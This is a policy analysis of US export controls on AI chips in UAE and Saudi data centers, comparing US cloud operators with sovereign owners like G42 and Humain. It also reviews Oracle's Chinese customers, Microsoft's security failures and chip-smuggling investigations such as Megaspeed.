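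| AWS Customer Agreement | Fees for the service in the previous 12 months | Both sides must comply; customer answers for how it uses the service | If use could expose AWS or others to liability, among other reasons | Not liable for acts or orders of government |
| Oracle Cloud Services Agreement | Fees for the service in the previous 12 months | US export law governs the customer's use | If a customer uses the service for an illegal act, among other reasons | Not liable if a government denies or cancels an export license |

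Of the three contracts, only Oracle's explicitly mentions the loss of an export license. It lets either side cancel the affected services if the loss lasts more than 30 days. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording probably leads to the same result, unless the operator lost the license by breaking its conditions. A customer could then argue that the loss was within the operator's control.

The cap still applies in most disputes. A bank that pays $1 million a month and loses service after a year can claim at most $12 million, even if the interruption costs it $50 million. A customer that joined a month ago can claim no more than a month's fees. The contracts generally exclude lost profits too, so most of the loss from a withdrawn license would fall on customers.

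An operator that suspends an innocent customer by mistake has similar protection. AWS can suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS to liability, so it can stop a suspicious training run before it has proof. This protection matters because, under the November rule, hesitating is riskier for the operator than being too cautious, at least once it has good reason to suspect a Chinese owner.

The customer's promise to follow export rules gives the operator a claim if the customer lied, and AWS also requires customers to cover certain third-party claims. Neither is worth much against a shell company with no assets. The operator remains liable to BIS whatever the contract says, so it has to pay its own penalty and then try to recover the money from the customer.

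Governments and large AI developers negotiate their own terms, which are usually private. A ministry that moves its services to a US-operated site could ask for a higher liability cap, a long notice period or a guaranteed copy of its data. Operators will be reluctant to promise service after an export license ends, because keeping the promise would break US law and expose them to a penalty, while breaking it could lead to a lawsuit in the Gulf.

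Business partners can lose more than customers do. Landlords such as Khazna invest in buildings that are worth much less without chips. If Microsoft lost its right to import chips, it would probably still owe rent on space it had already leased, but Khazna might not find a tenant for the next building. Amazon's standard AI Factory puts more of this risk on the customer, who supplies the building and the power. If Humain's contract is similar, Humain could be left with an expensive data hall and no chips to put in it.

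Microsoft has unusual protection against its UAE partner, G42, because G42 promised to pay financial penalties if it breaks their assurance agreement. The published terms do not show whether Microsoft owes G42 anything if the US government blocks the chips.

### People harmed by what a customer does

Suppose a tenant uses rented chips to build a model that helps it attack a hospital's computers. The hospital could try to sue the operator, but it would need a claim under ordinary civil law. US export law would not help the hospital much, because BIS and federal prosecutors enforce it and any penalty goes to the government.

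American law does not generally require a company to stop its customers from harming strangers, but there are exceptions, such as when the company knowingly helps with the harm. The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

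A cloud operator would rely on this decision, but its position is somewhat weaker than Twitter's. Twitter had hundreds of millions of users and did not negotiate with them individually. An operator that rents out 5,000 chips meets the tenant, agrees on a price and may help set up the machines. If it also received a specific warning and kept serving the tenant, a court might find that it did more than passively provide a service. The hospital would still have to show that the operator knowingly helped with the attack, which is much harder than showing that it checked its customers poorly.

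Data protection law creates a more definite duty. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, people can claim compensation from a cloud provider that breaks its own duties in handling their personal data. They can claim if the provider leaves their medical records unprotected, but not because one of its customers trains a dangerous model.

In the United States, an operator currently faces much more legal risk from BIS than from anyone its customers harm. Courts in other countries may be more generous to victims, and a Gulf court would apply its own law.

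### The same breach by three different companies

Suppose a sales manager in Abu Dhabi learns that a Chinese AI developer owns the tenant renting 5,000 chips, conceals this and signs the contract without a license. The manager might work for the US operator, its Emirati subsidiary or a local reseller.

| Manager's employer | Who is liable to BIS | What BIS would have to show | What Washington can threaten |
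|---|---|---|---|
| US operator | The operator, and the manager personally | That the manager's knowledge counts as the company's | Fines, prosecution, loss of chips and government contracts |
| Emirati subsidiary | The subsidiary, and quite possibly the parent | The same for the subsidiary; some role or responsibility of the parent | The same, mostly through the parent |
| Local reseller | The reseller, probably; the operator only if it knew or avoided finding out | That the reseller made or caused the transfer | A ban on chips and US technology; fines are harder to collect |

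Setting up a separate company in Abu Dhabi gives the American parent little protection. The EAR apply to the chips wherever they are, so even an Emirati subsidiary has to obey them. The parent is not automatically liable for everything the subsidiary does, but Microsoft, Cadence and Applied Materials all settled cases involving their foreign subsidiaries. The parent also holds most of the assets and needs BIS's approval to export more chips, so it has good reason to settle.

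The reseller is the hardest case for BIS because it knew about the Chinese owner but never held a chip, and the operator that assigned the machines did not know. BIS could accuse the reseller of causing an illegal transfer. The reseller might answer that no illegal transfer took place, because the operator had no knowledge of the owner and so needed no license.

BIS could avoid this argument by putting the reseller on its Entity List, which would restrict the reseller's access to American technology. In the November rule, BIS includes listing among the possible consequences for foreign companies involved in evasion. But a listing may do little harm to a small reseller that buys no chips of its own, and its owners could start a new company under another name.

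An operator can reduce this risk by requiring resellers to disclose the final customer behind every large order, and by approving those customers itself. The operator would then find it harder to claim ignorance if one of them turned out to be Chinese.

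## How does this differ from selling the chips to a sovereign owner?

On November 19, 2025, the US government authorized two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy and own the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That was roughly five to seven times the number covered by Microsoft's licenses from two months earlier, which allowed about 5,000 to 7,600 GB300 processors. Microsoft may not have asked for more, but the US government was clearly willing to allow large sales to sovereign owners.

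### The sales to G42 and Humain

The US Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. The text of the requirements is secret. When the department announced the approvals, BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were unsettled. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman, who favors the sales, urged the department to publish the requirements so that future buyers would know what to build.

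G42 obtained licenses for Nvidia chips during the Biden administration, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Under the Trump administration it waited longer than its American partners. Security was one reason, but the Commerce Department also reportedly pressed the UAE to make good on its promised US investments before approving the sale, according to Just Security.

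Neither Humain nor G42 is known to have published how many chips it has received. Humain got at least some of its chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. According to The National (2026), Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba announced in Washington in May 2026 that a "first batch" had reached the UAE and that more chips were on the way, but he gave no number. Just Security took the batch to be G42's and wrote that the company had received no other chips before July.

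Business Recorder valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. Soliman estimates that a 1-gigawatt site needs about 500,000 chips, so each approval covers about 7 percent of the chips needed for a site that size.

G42 and Humain have since come under different rules. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said he knew of no plans to authorize chips for the UAE beyond the existing quota, according to an AGBI report that MEXC reposted. Five months later, BIS let G42 import any number of chips without a license until April 6, 2027, so the 35,000-chip ceiling and the secret conditions on G42 probably lapsed. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) pointed out that no other country in the Middle East received this treatment. Humain therefore still needs licenses and must still meet the conditions placed on it.

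### What G42's compliance system controls

G42 keeps its controlled chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security systems and rules that it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. G42 and Semafor describe the main controls:

- **Equipment.** G42 uses only hardware from Western countries. The servers are physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so that someone who hacks a camera cannot easily reach a server.
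- **People.** G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centers.
- **Use.** G42 logs activity and watches it in real time. Its measurements could reveal a customer who is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.
- **Data.** The servers use encryption that follows a US government standard, FIPS 140-2.

A careful US operator would do much the same. G42 also says its controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency. This claim is weaker than a certificate, because organizations choose and adapt controls from the catalog, and G42 has not said which ones it uses.

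Al Otaiba promised in May 2025 that the RTE would involve regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. In November 2025, G42 said the RTE had approval under BIS guidelines, in a statement carried by the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7. The US State Department called it "already operational" in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). US officials have evidently examined the RTE, but the auditor's name and findings are not public. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* treats the controls as promises until G42 shows evidence of how they work. It also asks who can alter the records and whether the records show exceptions.

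#### The common operating picture

G42 wants to add a system, which it calls a common operating picture, that would let outsiders see where its American chips are and who uses them. It would track use down to the token, a fragment of text that a language model processes or generates. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the system could give US policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters in the UAE, as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). Helberg also said G42 had agreed to the system voluntarily.

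The system is at an earlier stage than some descriptions suggest. G42 announced only its "intent" to build it, and in April the State Department said G42 and its US partners were "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls it a pilot, while another embassy article describes it as if it already worked. In both, the embassy promises visibility to "US partners", which could mean BIS or only companies such as Microsoft.

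Even a finished token-counting system would show only how much a customer uses a model, not who owns the customer. G42 would still have to find that out, and US officials would have to trust its answer or check it themselves.

#### A stricter example in Saudi Arabia

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university in Saudi Arabia, owns the supercomputer Shaheen III. The export license required controls on AI models, screening of how researchers use the machine, and rules for handling data. KAUST added these to the work of a review committee that dates from 2009. The Commerce Department also approved the American firm Alvarez & Marsal as an outside security consultant for the project.

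Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that such oversight can bind a sovereign owner without slowing it down. It recommends approving each project separately, counting the hardware regularly, controlling the export of trained model weights and having an independent party check compliance continuously. The paper discloses that the firm has an interest in this conclusion, since it works for the KAUST project and its team helped design G42's RTE while at another firm.

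KAUST's case shows that a sovereign owner will accept an outside checker when it needs a license. But a university can review every research project, while a commercial cloud with thousands of customers would find it much harder to review all of their work. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledge that KAUST and G42 had advantages the next buyers may lack, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated license terms.

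### The two models point by point

The comparison below assumes that the US operator owns its chips, as Microsoft probably does in the UAE, and that the sovereign owner runs its own cloud.

| Point | US operator | Sovereign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | The American company | G42 or Humain |
| Who admits customers | The operator, sometimes through a local reseller | The owner |
| Who can stop a workload | The operator, on site or from the United States | The owner |
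| What the US can inspect | The operator's records, by court order if necessary; the site, if the host allows it | Whatever the owner or host agrees to show |
| Whom the US can punish | The operator, its parent and its managers | The owner, mainly by cutting off new chips; any assets it has in the United States |
| What survives a break in relations | Servers that the operator has locked or wiped | A working cluster without official support |
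| Who earns the rental income | The operator, which pays a local landlord | The owner |
| Who may train frontier models | The operator and customers it accepts | The owner and customers it accepts |

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, according to the rule BIS published in the Federal Register in July. The officer can look into suspicious shipments under either model. But with a US operator, BIS can compare what the officer sees in Abu Dhabi with records and witnesses in the United States, while most of G42's records are in Abu Dhabi.

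The rental income is large. At the $5 an hour assumed earlier for a GB300 processor, a fully rented cluster would bring in about $1.5 billion a year:

- 35,000 processors × 8,760 hours × $5 ≈ $1.5 billion

Nvidia earns the same from the chips whoever buys them. But if it sells them to G42 instead of an American cloud company, the United States gives up the cloud revenue and whatever influence the American company would gain from dealing directly with Emirati customers.

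The last row of the table matters most to people who worry about the UAE becoming an AI power in its own right. At 34 percent of its 16-bit capacity, the cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days:

- 35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.34 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26

That amount of computing is more than twice the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, though probably less than developers used for the largest models of 2026. No published US rule stops either G42 or an Emirati customer of Microsoft from training a model with that much computing. But Microsoft can turn the customer away, and no American company has that choice when G42 uses its own machines.

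### One cluster, four events

Suppose a data center in Abu Dhabi has 35,000 GB300 processors in December 2026. Either a US operator on BIS's approved list owns and runs them, or G42 does.

#### A Chinese-owned firm asks for capacity

A software company in Dubai wants to rent 2,000 processors. A Chinese AI developer owns the company through a holding company in Singapore. The order is ten times BIS's threshold, so the US operator and G42 would both need a license to serve the company if they knew who owned it.

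If a customer admits who owns it, both G42 and a US operator should refuse it or apply for a license. A customer with perfectly forged papers will probably fool both. G42 might be better at catching an imperfect forgery. With Sheikh Tahnoon as its chairman, it could ask the Emirati state to check company registers and visa records that a foreign company cannot see. G42 would also deal with the customer directly, whereas a US operator that sells through a reseller may never meet the customer.

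The models differ more if an employee suspects the truth. At the US operator, a manager who hides it risks prosecution in the United States, and the company can reduce its penalty by reporting the violation to BIS. G42 is less exposed to US courts and has more reason to worry about displeasing its own government, so its response could depend on that government's attitude to the Chinese customer.

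G42's past makes this a practical concern. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that, according to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China later used to improve its air-to-air missiles. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

#### The host government demands priority

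During a war or a cyberattack, the UAE government might ask for 10,000 of the processors at once while other customers are using most of them. US export rules wouldn't stop the government from using them, since its agencies are on the approved list.

When the host government wants computing power, the US operator can ask it to pay, wait its turn or use a data center abroad. The operator has contracts with the customers it would have to displace, some of whom are probably American. But the government can threaten the operator's permits and electricity supply, and in a real emergency the operator would most likely provide the machines.

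If the UAE government demanded processors from G42, the two would have little to negotiate, because the UAE's national security adviser is G42's chairman. G42's American customers could lose their capacity the same day, with no American company to argue for them. The government would probably get the processors either way, but a US operator can set a price and limit the damage to other customers.

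#### Washington withdraws permission

If relations worsen and BIS removes the cluster's owner from the approved list but does nothing else, both clusters keep running, because the list applies only to new deliveries.

The two arrangements differ most if Washington wants to stop machines already in place. From the United States, the US operator can lock out its customers within minutes, and it has strong reasons to obey a lawful order. The US government gave a similar order for AI models in June 2026. According to Alvarez & Marsal, it used an export control directive to order Anthropic to suspend two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models worldwide that day. Access later began to return for vetted users.

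G42 could ignore such an order and keep its cluster running. It would lose Nvidia's support and any American models that their developers withdrew, but it could run open-weight models instead, including Chinese ones. This independence is an advantage for a customer that holds its own chips, as Alvarez & Marsal point out, but it means the US government gives up the ability to switch the chips off.

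The US operator's advantage has limits here as well, since the UAE could seize the locked machines and put them back to work.

#### Someone tries to resell servers

Suppose a manager at the data center plans to sell ten racks to a buyer who will send them to China. The racks hold 720 processors, worth about $20 million based on Business Recorder's estimate for the whole order. Under both models, the sale would need a US license, and the monitoring screens would show almost immediately that ten racks had stopped reporting.

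Selling the chips to a sovereign owner leads to nearly the same outcomes as having a US cloud company operate them. G42 as a company would have little reason to take part in smuggling, because $20 million is small compared with the value of the chips it hopes to buy in future. Chips also don't usually leak through large, well-known data centers. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had sent $2.5 billion in servers through companies in Southeast Asia, which repackaged them for buyers in China. It is harder to notice that servers are missing if they never reached their supposed data center than if they disappear from a running one.

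Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, mocked the idea that "a chip sold to the UAE was like selling it to China". Sacks has a good case when it comes to stolen hardware. But an owner that decided to divert chips would be more dangerous than a dishonest manager, because nobody inside the company would report the missing racks. Satellite photographs cannot show whether racks are still inside a building, so Washington would need inspections or a reliable location check on each chip.

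### Arrangements between the two models

#### G42 as landlord and partner

Stargate UAE is harder to place in this comparison because it is a G42 facility that OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reports that American customers will both use and sell its computing power. The owner of the chips is not public.

If G42 owns the chips, Oracle or OpenAI would still have most of the control as operator while the contract lasts, because it would decide whom to serve and could stop a workload. Ownership becomes important when the contract ends, because G42 would keep the machines and could run them alone. Whether a company can receive the next shipment depends on where it is headquartered. After April 6, 2027, G42 may need a license for that shipment, while Oracle will not.

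The partners could therefore have Oracle import the chips and pass them to G42 later. That would be a transfer within the UAE, so it would also need a license if G42 had left the list by then.

#### G42 in the United States and Europe

G42 also operates data centers in the West. Its subsidiary Core42 runs a cluster of AMD chips in Buffalo, New York, that ranked 20th on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2025. G42 has other sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and France, and the UAE Embassy says Core42 is tripling its American capacity.

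An Emirati company operates a cluster in Buffalo, yet the US government has more power over that cluster than over Microsoft's in Abu Dhabi. The difference is due to location rather than headquarters or ownership. Because the Buffalo cluster is in the United States, federal agents can enter the building with a warrant, and no foreign government can cut off its electricity.

The November rule probably does not cover data centers inside the United States, so G42 might on paper be able to rent 2,000 processors in Buffalo to a Chinese company without the license it would need in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud company could do the same. French law governs the site in France. BIS does not require a license for G42 to receive chips there, but it does require one if the chips are for a large Chinese customer.

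These sites also give the US government leverage over G42, because BIS might be able to collect a fine in New York that it could not collect in Abu Dhabi.

#### The plan to make G42 American

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep G42's access to chips after April 2027. G42 could instead set up a new company in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. AGBI, a Gulf business news site, described the plans as early-stage.

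Just Security cites reports of an Emirati promise that American investors will hold most of G42's shares. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, as does Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala.

The effect would depend greatly on who bought the shares:

- **One large American technology company.** If Microsoft bought control, G42 would become a Microsoft subsidiary. It could then seemingly keep its access to chips under Microsoft's own approval. Microsoft would also be answerable for it in the United States.
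- **Many American investors.** Several funds could together own 60 percent without any of them running the company. If Sheikh Tahnoon kept the deciding votes, G42 would be mostly American-owned but still under Emirati control.
- **A new American company.** G42 could place its chips in a US company and lease them back. Washington would then have a legal owner it could sue, but G42's staff might still choose the customers and run the machines.

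American ownership would mainly change whom the United States can punish and whose records it can demand. The servers would stay abroad, and the same people might still be the ones who can stop a workload. To have the same power it has with a US operator, Washington would need American managers and an American-controlled control plane as well as American shareholders.

Under this arrangement, the UAE would give up national ownership, its main gain from buying chips instead of renting them. That may be why the talks are still exploratory.

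### Can Washington bind a sovereign owner?

Supporters of the sales believe an agreement, backed by inspections and the promise of more chips, is enough. Helberg said the State Department had done "very thorough due diligence" on G42 and that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had cut its ties to China. He also said the UAE had taken verifiable steps whenever the United States raised concerns. Al Otaiba says his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging.

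A Gulf government that wants a 5-gigawatt campus has much to lose by breaking these assurances, because it needs new American chips every year. Refusing to sell might also push buyers toward China. Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Soliman argues that chip sales keep the Gulf tied to American technology.

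Critics doubt that this leverage will last. A Just Security article argues that the administration gave up control over computing power, one of America's most valuable assets, without getting any visible new security commitments in return. It warns that American model weights in the Gulf may become harder to protect as Washington loses visibility and legal authority there. It also objects that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese customers, which was true at the time, but the November rule has since restored a limit for large ones.

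Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, expects the UAE to become both a rival to American cloud companies and "a back door for China". Even if G42 obeyed every rule, it would still compete with those companies for scarce chips and customers.

Some opponents question the US government's motives for approving the sales. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* says Emirati officials and entities invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the president's inauguration. It counts at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the investment bought access to chips, and TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct. But if the government did approve the sales for reasons other than security,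 it may be reluctant to punish G42 for breaking the terms.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long the need for new chips will make a sovereign owner follow US rules. That need is strong while most of the Abu Dhabi campus is unbuilt and American chips are the best available. It would weaken if G42 built up a large stock, which the July rule allows, or if Huawei's chips caught up. A US operator also depends on its host, but it has to obey US law even when it needs no more chips.

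The KAUST case suggests that the supporters are right about what a license can achieve. In the UAE, however, BIS has removed the license that would give an audit legal force, and G42's common operating picture is voluntary, so G42 could end the monitoring. When BIS decides whether to extend G42's approval, it could fix this by making outside audits and access to the monitoring system conditions of staying on the list. Just Security expected scrutiny of the Emirati deals to intensify if Congress changed hands. Congress did change hands in the November 2026 elections, so BIS will probably have to defend its decision.

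## Have US operators earned the trust placed in them?

No one is publicly known to have smuggled controlled AI chips out of a foreign data center run by a large US cloud company. The companies' choice of customers is more troubling. Oracle has been a major supplier of rented AI chips to Chinese firms, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Microsoft has also had serious security failures. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department licenses the chips' export.

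### Chinese customers on American clouds

#### Oracle and ByteDance

US rules kept ByteDance from buying Nvidia's best chips for use in China, but not from using them in the United States. By 2024 it was renting such chips there from Oracle, according to The Information's *China’s Nvidia Loophole*. Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* describes two small American cloud providers that refused to rent H100 servers to ByteDance and China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, because the deals seemed to go against the spirit of the restrictions.

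Oracle's growth with ByteDance has been most striking in Southeast Asia. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimated that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips, and reported a widespread belief that most of Oracle's AI chips in the region served ByteDance. It credits the partnership with helping to make Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, part of the world's second-largest hub of AI data centers. These are analysts' estimates, not company figures. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Faces China Chip Rule* (Scott, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Oracle was still running several data centers in Malaysia that served ByteDance.

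Oracle and ByteDance also share a landlord, the Singapore developer DayOne, which used to be the international arm of the Chinese company GDS. In mid-2025, ByteDance was DayOne's largest customer and Oracle its second largest. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle planned to become the only tenant at DayOne plots on the Indonesian island of Batam with room for at least 120 megawatts. DayOne therefore has a commercial reason to please ByteDance, much as Khazna has reason to please the UAE government.

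None of this is known to have broken US law. BIS did not treat renting out chips as an export, and until November 19, 2026, it was not enforcing a country-wide license requirement for Malaysia or Indonesia. Oracle probably had no license conditions to follow there. Microsoft had conditions in Abu Dhabi, where its 2024 license reportedly banned training models for Chinese customers. Oracle's business in Johor is therefore evidence that it will sell to Chinese companies on a large scale where the law allows, but not that it would ignore a license condition in the Gulf.

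Oracle is also responsible for policing ByteDance's technology. It is the "Trusted Security Partner" in the arrangement that kept TikTok running in the United States, and its duties include helping to review ByteDance's source code. In a May 2026 letter, Senator Ed Markey (2026) asked Oracle for details that would show whether the safeguards were "meaningful or merely cosmetic". The conflict of interest is similar to the one with chips, because Oracle is checking one of its biggest customers.

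#### The Tencent lease

Around October 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, would rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for five years, at an estimated cost of $7 billion. On November 4 the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the lease after US officials raised concerns, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had meanwhile asked Tencent to support Chinese chips, so American pressure may not have been the only cause. Oracle and Tencent have not confirmed any of this.

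The type of chip and the host countries are not public either, as Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal*, pointed out. The price gives a hint:

- 100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.4 billion chip-hours
- $7 billion ÷ 4.4 billion ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

That is about a third of the $5 an hour assumed earlier for a GB300, so Tencent was probably getting an older chip such as the H100, a very large discount, or both. Even 100,000 H100s would have about 130 times the computing power that the November rule allows without a license. If Tencent used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its chips, it could repeat DeepSeek's training of V3 in 28 hours.

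The lease was legal when Oracle signed it. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access to controlled chips. The Senate version was still in committee in March, so US officials had to rely on persuasion.

The cancellation supports both sides of the argument about US operators. Officials objected, and a $7 billion contract was cancelled within about five weeks, without a court order or a new rule. A Malaysian cloud company probably wouldn't have given way so easily unless Nvidia threatened to stop supplying it. But Oracle signed the lease several months after the House had voted overwhelmingly to regulate such deals.

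#### Amazon and Microsoft

Chinese universities and research institutes have used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds through Chinese intermediaries. Reuters examined public tender documents in August 2024 and found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Four of them named AWS. Shenzhen University, for instance, used an intermediary to get an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, on which it spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). Sichuan University planned to buy access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure.

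These purchases were tiny. At $5 an hour, $28,000 buys 5,600 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Amazon said it complied with US trade law, which did not generally ban such rentals. A customer of this size would also stay far below BIS's new threshold. The use of intermediaries is a bigger concern than the amounts, because intermediaries could hide a large Chinese customer in the same way.

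#### What the companies have changed

Oracle does not appear to have said publicly what it will do about ByteDance. It could apply for licenses before the February 17 deadline, end the contracts, or keep only the work on recommender systems. The last option relies on an exemption that operators can use only if they meet reporting and due-diligence requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

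The day before the Tencent report, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of the services on future contracts must go to non-Chinese customers. This limit is weak for large sites. It would let a data center with 10,000 GB300 processors use up to 4,900 of them for Chinese customers, while BIS requires a license for more than 200.

### Microsoft's security failures

#### The stolen key

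Cloud companies use secret signing keys to create digital passes that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who steals a key can forge the passes. In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

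The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, investigated and published its findings in 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Several of the details are embarrassing:

- The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage.
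- The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it open business and government email too.
- The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.
- Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It left an inaccurate explanation on its website for months.

The board also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the case is stronger evidence about Microsoft than about US operators in general. Brad Smith told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The company officially made security its top priority, and it tied part of its executives' pay to security.

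The theft involved email, but the control plane an operator uses to manage AI chips depends on the same kind of login system. Someone who could forge an administrator's credentials might be able to assign machines or copy model weights in Abu Dhabi remotely. Careful customer screening would not prevent this, because the intruder is not a customer.

#### Engineers in China

In July 2025, the investigative news outlet ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Because the engineers could not log in themselves, they gave instructions to "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances, who typed in the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised and might not recognize a harmful command.

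There is no public evidence that anyone in China misused the system. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department. The plan mentioned escorts but not that the engineers were in China.

Within days of the first story, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he had sent the company a formal letter of concern and was requiring an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers.

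The escort system matters for chips abroad because Microsoft's 2024 license for the UAE reportedly barred people in China from access to the facility. Microsoft has many engineers in China, so it would have to keep out some of its own staff. If the license condition were badly worded, Microsoft might satisfy it by using an escort while an engineer in China still did the actual work. Nobody has reported that Microsoft used escorts this way in the UAE, and it seems less likely to do so after the reaction to the escort system in 2025.

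Microsoft acted in the first case only after the State Department revealed the problem, and in the second only after journalists did. The Guardian also revealed the Israeli military unit's use of Azure before Microsoft acted. Microsoft generally acted quickly once the matter was public, but this is a poor substitute for finding problems itself.

### Operators from other countries

Non-US operators have also rented chips to ByteDance legally. Aolani Cloud, a company with Singaporean investors and a holding company in the Cayman Islands, has leased ByteDance servers with H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder. Nvidia defended the arrangement, saying that export rules allow such clouds "by design". Aolani said that it followed all the rules and that its customers had no claim on the chips. Oracle could have made a similar defense of its own business in Johor.

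#### Megaspeed

The most serious allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. In an October 2025 letter to Lutnick, Republican Senator Tom Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a Chinese company, 7Road, and as part of a network for diverting chips to China. Early reports put its purchases at about $2 billion. By November 2026, Johnson was citing reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

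Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of diversion. Officials saw that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Comparing imports with data center capacity is a useful test because chips need a lot of power. At the $50,000 per processor assumed earlier, $12 billion would buy about 240,000 GB300 processors. These need 480 to 600 megawatts, so a company that claimed to be running them all would have to show very large data centers.

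Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating the company separately since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

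These are all still allegations. In November 2026 the US agencies were still promising to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". There are no publicly known charges against Megaspeed, and it is not publicly known how many chips, if any, reached China.

The investigation has become controversial. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, saying that a senior Commerce official had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents declined a meeting, but some officials thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. House Democrats asked Lutnick for the relevant records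 by December 1.

#### Smuggling through middlemen

Megaspeed is one of several cases. Singapore opened a fraud investigation into shipments of Nvidia servers after an anonymous tip, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A few months earlier, Nvidia had reportedly asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. In other schemes that US authorities uncovered, companies misdeclared shipments, bought through shell companies, or took the chips out of servers after an inspection.

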